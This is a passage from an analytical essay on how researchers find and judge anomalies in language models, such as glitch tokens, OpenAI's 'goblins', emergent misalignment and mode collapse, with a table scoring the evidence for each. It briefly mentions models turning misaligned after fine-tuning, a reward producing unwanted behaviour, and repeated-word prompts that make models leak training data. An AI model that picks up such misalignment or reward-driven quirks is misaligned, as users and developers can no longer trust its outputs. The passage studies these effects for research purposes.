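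One objection is that vivid outputs misrepresent the model because people select them. Anyone who reads enough completions will find a few that seem to contradict what they believed about the model. Readers then select again by voting on posts. LessWrong's topic page *Glitch Tokens*, edited by Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), lists the first ' petertodd' post with 192 points and Lao Mein's catalogue of the tokens' sources with 38. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the catalogue came out later, when interest had probably faded. Still, a newcomer who starts with the most popular posts will read about demons long before reaching the data on token counts.

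Selective reporting can make a rare output look typical, but it can't produce a failure that shows up in a count of the whole vocabulary. When Li and colleagues counted, unrelated answers like "distribute" were a small minority of the failures. The objection therefore weakens the case for taking the insults as a sign of what GPT-3 was really like, but not the claim that the models failed to repeat certain tokens. An oddity that has only been quoted is a reason to start counting, and the first premise is reliable only for oddities that someone has counted.

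The commenter who blamed hubness objected instead that the working account already covered the anomaly. Their colleague recalled a music search system that kept returning the same Joni Mitchell track for no obvious reason, and hubness turned out to be the cause. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (2025) partly supports them. It reports that unwanted hubs generally affect nearest-neighbour comparisons between vocabulary entries in a model's unembedding table, and predicts the same for embeddings. However, theory usually attributes such hubs to distances becoming nearly equal in a space with many dimensions, and the researchers were surprised not to find this in every case. So even this familiar effect wasn't fully understood in language models, and it doesn't explain why ChatGPT answered "distribute".

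### The dispute over hindsight

Critics can also argue that glitch tokens were predictable, because a model is likely to handle an input badly if it has barely seen it in training. If so, the tokens never conflicted with the working account of how models behave, and they weren't anomalies.

A later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins's post agreed that the tokens no longer seem surprising now that the mechanism is known, but thought this "smacks of hindsight bias". The reviewer wondered what else would look bizarre in advance but obvious afterwards.

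To show how strange the outputs were, the reviewer pointed out that a person who sees an unfamiliar written symbol wouldn't respond by spelling out a complaint about a world of madness. The reviewer admitted that this comparison might be unfair, since a person can see the lines and dots in a symbol, while a model receives a token as an indivisible unit. People who were born deaf or blind and later gained the missing sense may be a better comparison, and they don't announce "You are a banana" either. But neither comparison shows what an engineer could have predicted about a language model. What people knew or guessed beforehand is more useful evidence for that.

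The earlier LessWrong post on GPT-2's embeddings had correctly suggested the cause, which was that the odd tokens were missing from the training text. But "unfamiliar input gives odd output" is a poor prediction if taken literally, because GPT-J copied every nonsense string and failed on most of the glitch tokens. To predict this, a critic would have had to know that the output depends on whether the model has learned the token, not on whether the string looks familiar.

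They would also have needed to know which vocabulary OpenAI was using. One commenter explained how training treats unseen tokens in models with tied and untied embeddings, but was most surprised to learn that GPT-3 still had GPT-2's vocabulary. So even someone with the right theory could have lacked the fact needed to apply it. Nobody seems to have predicted the "distribute" response or the insults, which remain unexplained.

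OpenAI released GPT-4o 15 months after the posts, with hundreds of gambling and pornography phrases in its vocabulary. Developers can evidently leave a known type of problem in place, so they might not have removed the tokens even if they had foreseen the problem.

The critics are therefore right that some failure was predictable, but they overstate how much anyone could have said about it in advance. Researchers could settle such disputes about future anomalies by writing down their predictions before running the test. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends this practice, called preregistration, for research on surprising behaviour in neural networks.

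Some optimists about AI safety dismiss mesa-optimizers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own) as too much like science fiction. The reviewer replied that ' SolidGoldMagikarp' sounds like science fiction too. That is a fair answer to people who reject an idea only because it's weird, but it doesn't make mesa-optimizers any more likely.

### Cheap to find, hard to replicate

There is good evidence that probing takes few resources. Waligóra's search of GPT-4's vocabulary cost less than $25. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models are easier to study than most complex systems in nature, because researchers can store an experiment and repeat it without disturbing what they observe. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that people usually study surprising effects in their simplest form, which requires little computing power and mostly textbook knowledge.

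Open-ended attention can also catch things that routine checks miss. According to OpenAI, ordinary bugs often show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, but the goblins appeared gradually without either. Users and a few employees noticed them first, which took little effort, but the company needed its private rewards and training data to find the cause.

The main weakness of hunting anomalies is that the results can be hard to replicate. Even an anomaly that was easy to find is of little use if the model disappears before anyone can check it. Holtzman and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that companies often withdraw closed models, and that these models change from day to day and give unstable answers to queries that should always have the same result. The ' petertodd' outputs ran into all of these problems.

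Glitch tokens can recur in later models, though. After OpenAI changed the vocabulary, Martin Fell, a LessWrong user, found new ones in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models generally treated his favourite, " ForCanBeConverted", as a specific word, which varied with the context. If he asked for a story, he tended to get a fairly formulaic one with the random word inserted. He found this less interesting and varied than GPT-3's behaviour, and much of what had made GPT-3's answers famous was missing.

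Because probing takes so little effort, there is also little excuse for leaving out controls. Running Watkins's Bible prompt with an ordinary surname would have taken about as much effort as running it with ' petertodd'. Researchers working on a closed model should probably run the control on the same day, because they may not get another chance.

### A fault in the data

The glitch tokens are a good example of an unplanned discovery. Rumbelow and Watkins set out to develop a method for generating prompts, but they named their post after one of the tokens and mentioned the method only in brackets, as "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)".

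One might object that glitch tokens revealed only a fault in data handling. The mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text shows something about how OpenAI prepared its data, but arguably nothing about how models think.

The mismatch explains why some tokens got little training, but not what training then did to them. Lazić and colleagues had to study that separately, and their experiments with held-out tokens showed something about how models learn. They didn't show how models reason, and the critics are mostly right on that point. Research on repeated words revealed more about a model's internal workings, because it led researchers to attention sinks and particular neurons.

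Faults in data and training can also be worth finding for their own sake. The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI thought was harmless. The company says its investigation produced new tools for auditing model behavior, but it gives too little detail for outsiders to judge them.

A bigger problem for the third premise is that its supporters can cite only investigations that were written up. Researchers rarely publish an account of an oddity they gave up on, so nobody knows how often investigating one uncovers a cause. ' newcom' is one of the few recorded failures. If each investigation takes a week, finding a cause takes five weeks of work on average when one in five investigations succeeds, but about a year when only one in fifty does. The examples that supporters cite are compatible with both rates.

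A related worry is that researchers can't know in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that an estimate of usefulness can be noisy without being random, and that researchers and funding bodies make such estimates all the time. This is reasonable, but it only suggests that researchers can choose better than chance, not that the average investigation is worth the time.

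### What counts as a payoff

Whether anomalies are worth hunting also depends on what one hopes to get from an investigation. Some people regard a stable effect that researchers can produce and control as progress in itself, while others think it has little value until it improves a more general theory.

#### The case for general theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar make the second case. They discuss three edge cases, meaning surprising behaviours that can be studied in isolation but rarely matter in practice.

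| Phenomenon | What researchers saw | Why it matters little in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent | As a network gets more parameters, its error on new data falls, rises, then falls again | It generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size |
| Grokking | A network does well on new examples only long after it has learned its training examples perfectly | It occurs mostly on small, artificial datasets |
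| Lottery tickets | A large untrained network contains a small part that could be trained alone to the same accuracy | Nobody has a practical way to find that part before training |

The papers that introduced these effects together had 7,272 citations by June 2025, and 149 papers at the NeurIPS 2024 conference alone mentioned at least one of the three. Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said he no longer thinks people should work on it, although he believes it holds lessons about how to do science.

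Jeffares and van der Schaar worry that much of this effort produces explanations that fit one effect and have no further use. As a parody, they rounded the parameters of some networks and counted how many were prime numbers. The count closely tracked performance on new data in examples of both double descent and grokking, so it could be said to "explain" them. But a developer who tried to improve a network by changing the number of primes would be wasting their time. Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that the complete list of a network's calculations is already a perfect description of it. The list predicts every output exactly, but we learn no general principle from it.

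They consider an effect useful when it tests a belief that matters elsewhere. Double descent seemed to contradict the standard view that once added complexity starts to hurt a model's performance, adding more won't help. Work on grokking exposed numerical problems in softmax and led to a more stable version. By this standard, explaining how training treats unseen tokens is a broader result than tracing ' TheNitromeFan' to a counting forum, because the explanation applies to any model with such tokens.

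#### The case for stable effects

The best argument for the other side is a thought experiment by Holtzman and colleagues. They imagine a laboratory releasing the "Newformer", a model with a completely new design that outperforms every existing one and costs too much for anyone to train again. Explanations based on the internal parts of today's models would be useless. But researchers could immediately test whether the Newformer repeats phrases too often or stumbles over spelling mistakes, because these tests need only its outputs.

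A well-described behaviour can outlast the theory that was supposed to explain it. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with language models, which used to be built from recurrent networks that read text one step at a time. Researchers still couldn't explain how these models worked when the current design replaced them, and some of the tools for studying their internal parts didn't carry over.

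Researchers can also use a model's behaviour to decide where to look. In 2019 Al-Rfou and colleagues observed that models of the current design could copy from earlier text. This led others to find the parts of the network that do the copying, and then parts that continue more abstract patterns. These later parts seem to help models learn from examples in a prompt. The first researchers might not have studied copying if they had needed a general theory to justify their interest in it.

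Holtzman and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a behaviour explains. They treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input. Its value is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the output,

I = H(output) − H(output | prediction)

where H is entropy. They also prefer rules that are short, since a rule as complicated as the model would explain nothing.

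How informative a rule about anomalies is depends on which inputs one considers. For example, the rule that GPT-3 models tend to fail on Rumbelow and Watkins's 374 tokens is almost useless for predicting what a typical user will see, because these tokens are rare in everyday text. But if every sequence of tokens counts equally, a prompt of 100 tokens has a 53% chance of containing at least one of the 374 (1 − (1 − 374/50,257)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53), so the rule is quite informative. This may explain part of the disagreement about glitch tokens, because people who want a useful model and people who want a complete description of it care about different inputs.

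#### Where the two sides differ

The two sides agree on more than one might expect. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to catalogue effects carefully, share their code and get more credit for exploratory studies. Holtzman and colleagues look for simple behaviours that carry over to different settings, rather than a new explanation for every strange prompt. The two sides would also have little reason to disagree about the goblins, which affected a product people were using, because Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that a practical problem can justify searching for a specific fix.

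The arguments differ most over a stable effect that no theory yet explains, such as the contrast between ' petertodd' and "petertogg". The contrast was large and came from a fair comparison, so it was a real result about text-davinci-003. But nobody can now use it to test an idea about that model, so it is hard to see what further progress it could support. The same contrast in an open model would be more useful, even without an explanation, because anyone with a better theory could go back and test it.

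### Scoring the cases

The table applies the five tests from the section on phenomena to the main cases. The scores are this reference's own judgement of the published evidence, not of each case's importance. "Untested" means no test has been reported.

| Case | Repeats | Survives changes | Control | Second method | Predicts new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
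| ' newcom' | Yes | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ' petertodd' | Yes | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Goblins | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Repeated words | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode collapse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Untested | No |
| Seahorse emoji | Yes | Partly | Untested | Partly | Untested |

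For under-trained tokens, the last score covers only how well the explanation predicts which tokens will fail. A critic who thinks it should also predict the output "distribute" would lower the score to "partly".

The string ' newcom' appeared in answers about many tokens, but in only one model. Rumbelow and Watkins didn't report how often it appeared when they asked about ordinary words, so there is no control for comparison.

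The ' petertodd' outputs changed with the wording of the prompt and the model, and some had changed by late 2023. Their consistency is therefore open to dispute, although Watkins's counts show the same themes recurring over hundreds of completions. The comparison with "petertogg" is a good control for the references to AI, but the lists of villains had no control.

The goblin case is rated "partly" for the control because OpenAI hasn't reported training the same model with and without the reward. Usage figures, reward scores and training data are three different kinds of evidence, but they all come from OpenAI. The increase in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 fits the explanation, but OpenAI saw the increase before publishing any prediction.

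Repeated words are rated "partly" for surviving changes because repeating some words doesn't cause the error in Llama 2. The high scores apply only to the breakdown, not to the claim that it makes models output their training data.

The scores for emergent misalignment may look generous because researchers still disagree about its cause. The exact rates of misalignment depend on the judge, but the choice of judge can't explain why training on secure code didn't produce it. The score for predicting new cases rests on Wang and colleagues' tests with other kinds of bad advice. A rival explanation based on how the model represents the data might have predicted those results too, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

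Mode collapse depended on the type of prompt. The base model davinci was a useful control, but it probably wasn't the model that text-davinci-002 came from. Janus looked at both repeated answers and token probabilities, but these aren't independent methods, because a model's answers are drawn from those probabilities. The only "no" in the table is for the original explanation, RLHF, which the later comparison contradicted.

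Models from different companies struggled with the seahorse emoji, but no study has systematically tested different wordings of the prompt. The logit lens is another way to examine the failure, but it only reads the model's internal states without changing them. Nobody has reported the obvious control of testing other emoji that don't exist.
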